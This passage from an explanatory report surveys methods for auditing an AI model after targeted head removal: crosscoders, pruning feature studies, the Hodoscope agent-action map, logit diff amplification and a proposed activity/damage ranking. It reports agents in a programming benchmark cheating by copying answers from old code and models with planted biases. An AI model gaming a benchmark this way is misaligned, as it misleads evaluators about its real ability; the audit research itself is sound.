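Other methods compare the models' activations instead of their answers. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder for two models at once. It reads the same text with both and learns a list of features, each with one vector for model A and another for model B. From the few features active at a given point, it tries to reconstruct both models' activations. The relative length of a feature's vectors indicates which model uses it:

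share of A = |vector in A| / (|vector in A| + |vector in B|)

A value near 1 suggests that only model A has the feature, and a value near 0.5 suggests that both do. If A is the company's original assistant, a feature with a value near 1 may be something the removal destroyed.

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, explain that crosscoder training favors shared features, because a shared feature helps reconstruct both models' activations. They therefore reserved some features for each model. In a simulation with 2,048 known concepts, about 51 of them exclusive to each model, this change recovered more of the exclusive concepts but usually produced more false alarms. In a comparison of real models, the method found a feature in Qwen3-8B for agreement with Chinese government positions, and adjusting that feature changed how much the model censored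 its answers.

This evidence comes from models that differ far more than an assistant does before and after losing 32 heads. The applications of model diffing listed by Barez and colleagues also involve training or different architectures. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) found that the standard method of training crosscoders wrongly labels some features as exclusive to the chat model. A revised method largely fixed this, but the analysis concentrated on features that appeared only after chat training. It mostly did not explore features found only in the earlier model, and an audit of a removal needs to find the features that disappeared.

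One study seems to suggest that rare behaviors survive pruning. In *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on three small models before and after pruning and looked for matching features. In a Llama model with half its weights pruned, 91% of the rarest fifth of features had a match, compared with 23% of the most common fifth.

Part of this difference may come from the method. Autoencoders trained on the same model from different random starting points shared fewer than 4% of their features. Yet autoencoders for the original and lightly pruned models typically shared more than half, probably because they had the same starting point. Rarely active features change little during training, so they could match even if pruning had damaged the behaviors they represent. Borobia and colleagues also found that the best-matched features affected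 the model's output no more than the worst-matched ones. An auditor therefore can't treat a feature's survival as evidence that the model still has the corresponding behavior.

### Actions that one version takes more often

*Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) compares actions, such as running a command or editing a file, across groups of AI agents. A language model summarizes each action, and software places similar summaries close together on a map. The map highlights areas where one group has more actions than the others, and a person reads examples from those areas.

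Zhong and colleagues used this tool to discover that agents in a programming benchmark were copying answers from old versions of the code. After the organizers closed the loophole, one model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%. In three tests, including this one, reading in the tool's suggested order turned up a confirmed case of cheating within about four actions. Reading in random order took 6 to 23 times as long. In the test where the tool helped most, 1.1% of the actions were cheating.

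The method needs a comparison group, and the original model can serve as one by attempting the same tasks. The company should look for actions that became less common as well as those that became more common, since a lost ability would appear only in the original's actions. But Zhong and colleagues warn that a very rare behavior may not form a visible cluster. Among 26,000 actions, a behavior that occurs once in 10,000 would appear only two or three times.

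### Exaggerating the change

A rare side effect is easier to find if an auditor makes it more frequent. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* does this by exaggerating the difference between the two models' logits:

amplified = after + α · (after − before)

If a removal lowers an insult's logit from 5 to 4, amplifying the change with an α of 2 lowers it further, to 2. In one experiment, a model fine-tuned on medical advice that was 5% bad gave a harmful answer to an unrelated question about once in 10,000 attempts. Amplification raised this to about once in 30.

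Amplification can reveal a problem but doesn't measure how common it is. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) gives a method for estimating the problem's rate from amplified answers once the auditor knows what to count. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct measurements. Both teams tested changes made by training, so someone would need to check whether exaggerating the effect of deleted heads produces real side effects or just broken text.

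*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's logits on ordinary text before and after fine-tuning, and lists the tokens that fine-tuning raises most often. Training on cake recipes, for example, can make "cake" more likely even in unrelated passages. In models with planted biases, the list pointed to more than a third of the biases. The method might work less well for a removal, because a deleted head may have had almost no effect on the logits for unrelated text. Counting how often a token changes also favors common changes over rare ones.

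### Starting from the deleted components

An auditor checking a removal has an advantage over most of these studies because the company knows exactly which attention heads it deleted. The company could search a large collection of text for passages where those heads were most active in the original model, then test similar requests first. This is still a proposal, since no published study of a targeted removal appears to have done it.

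There are close precedents. *Finding Deviated Behaviors of the Compressed DNN Models for Image Classifications* (2021) searched for images that a compressed classifier and its original label differently. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) compared the loss on individual tokens with and without each attention head. The company could calculate two scores for each token in a varied collection of text:

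activity = |output of the deleted head − its average output|

damage = log-probability of the next token before the removal − log-probability after it

Removing a head removes the constant part of its output on every text, so ordinary tests are likely to detect any harm from losing that part. The activity score therefore subtracts the average, to mark the places where the head was doing something specific to the text.

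Average perplexity is a poor predictor of lost ability under compression, and it can hide rare harm that the damage score reveals. If the removal does serious harm on only one token in 10,000, the average barely changes. But if we ranked 10 million tokens by damage, the 1,000 affected ones would be near the top, as long as few others changed as much.

The damage score can miss a behavior if other heads compensate for the removal on these particular passages, but the activity score would still mark those passages as worth testing with other wording. High activity doesn't prove that the model needed the head, whereas the damage score shows whether losing it had an effect.

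The company could then proceed as follows:

1. Group the highest-ranked passages by what they have in common. *BehaviorBox* (2025) offers one way to do this, with a sparse autoencoder that finds specific kinds of text on which one model predicts worse than another.
2. Write new requests that call for the same ability, and compare both models' answers.
3. Repeat the search after deleting random heads, to see which passages rank high after almost any removal.
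4. Run a full test of any behavior that seems to have declined.

Usage logs would be a good source of text. If 3 million requests include 300 for exact quotations, a random sample of 100 will almost certainly contain none. But if all 300 are among the 3,000 requests on which the deleted heads were most active, a random sample of 100 from those 3,000 would contain about ten. The same requests could serve as starting prompts for an agent like Google DeepMind's, which had little information to work with when none of its starting prompts contained the trigger.

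The ranking can still miss side effects. When two tokens are nearly tied, a modest contribution from a head can decide the answer, even if the head's activity is far below its peak. Setting a head to zero can also cause errors in later components on texts where its output was close to average. The damage score should catch some of these cases, but only if the text contains a good answer. The logs would be a poor source of good answers if the original assistant often made mistakes.

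Neither score can find an ability that nothing in the collection requires. If the deleted heads help the assistant keep track of who said what, long conversations between several people should rank high. But if the collection contains only short requests from single users, the heads might appear to do nothing except produce insults.
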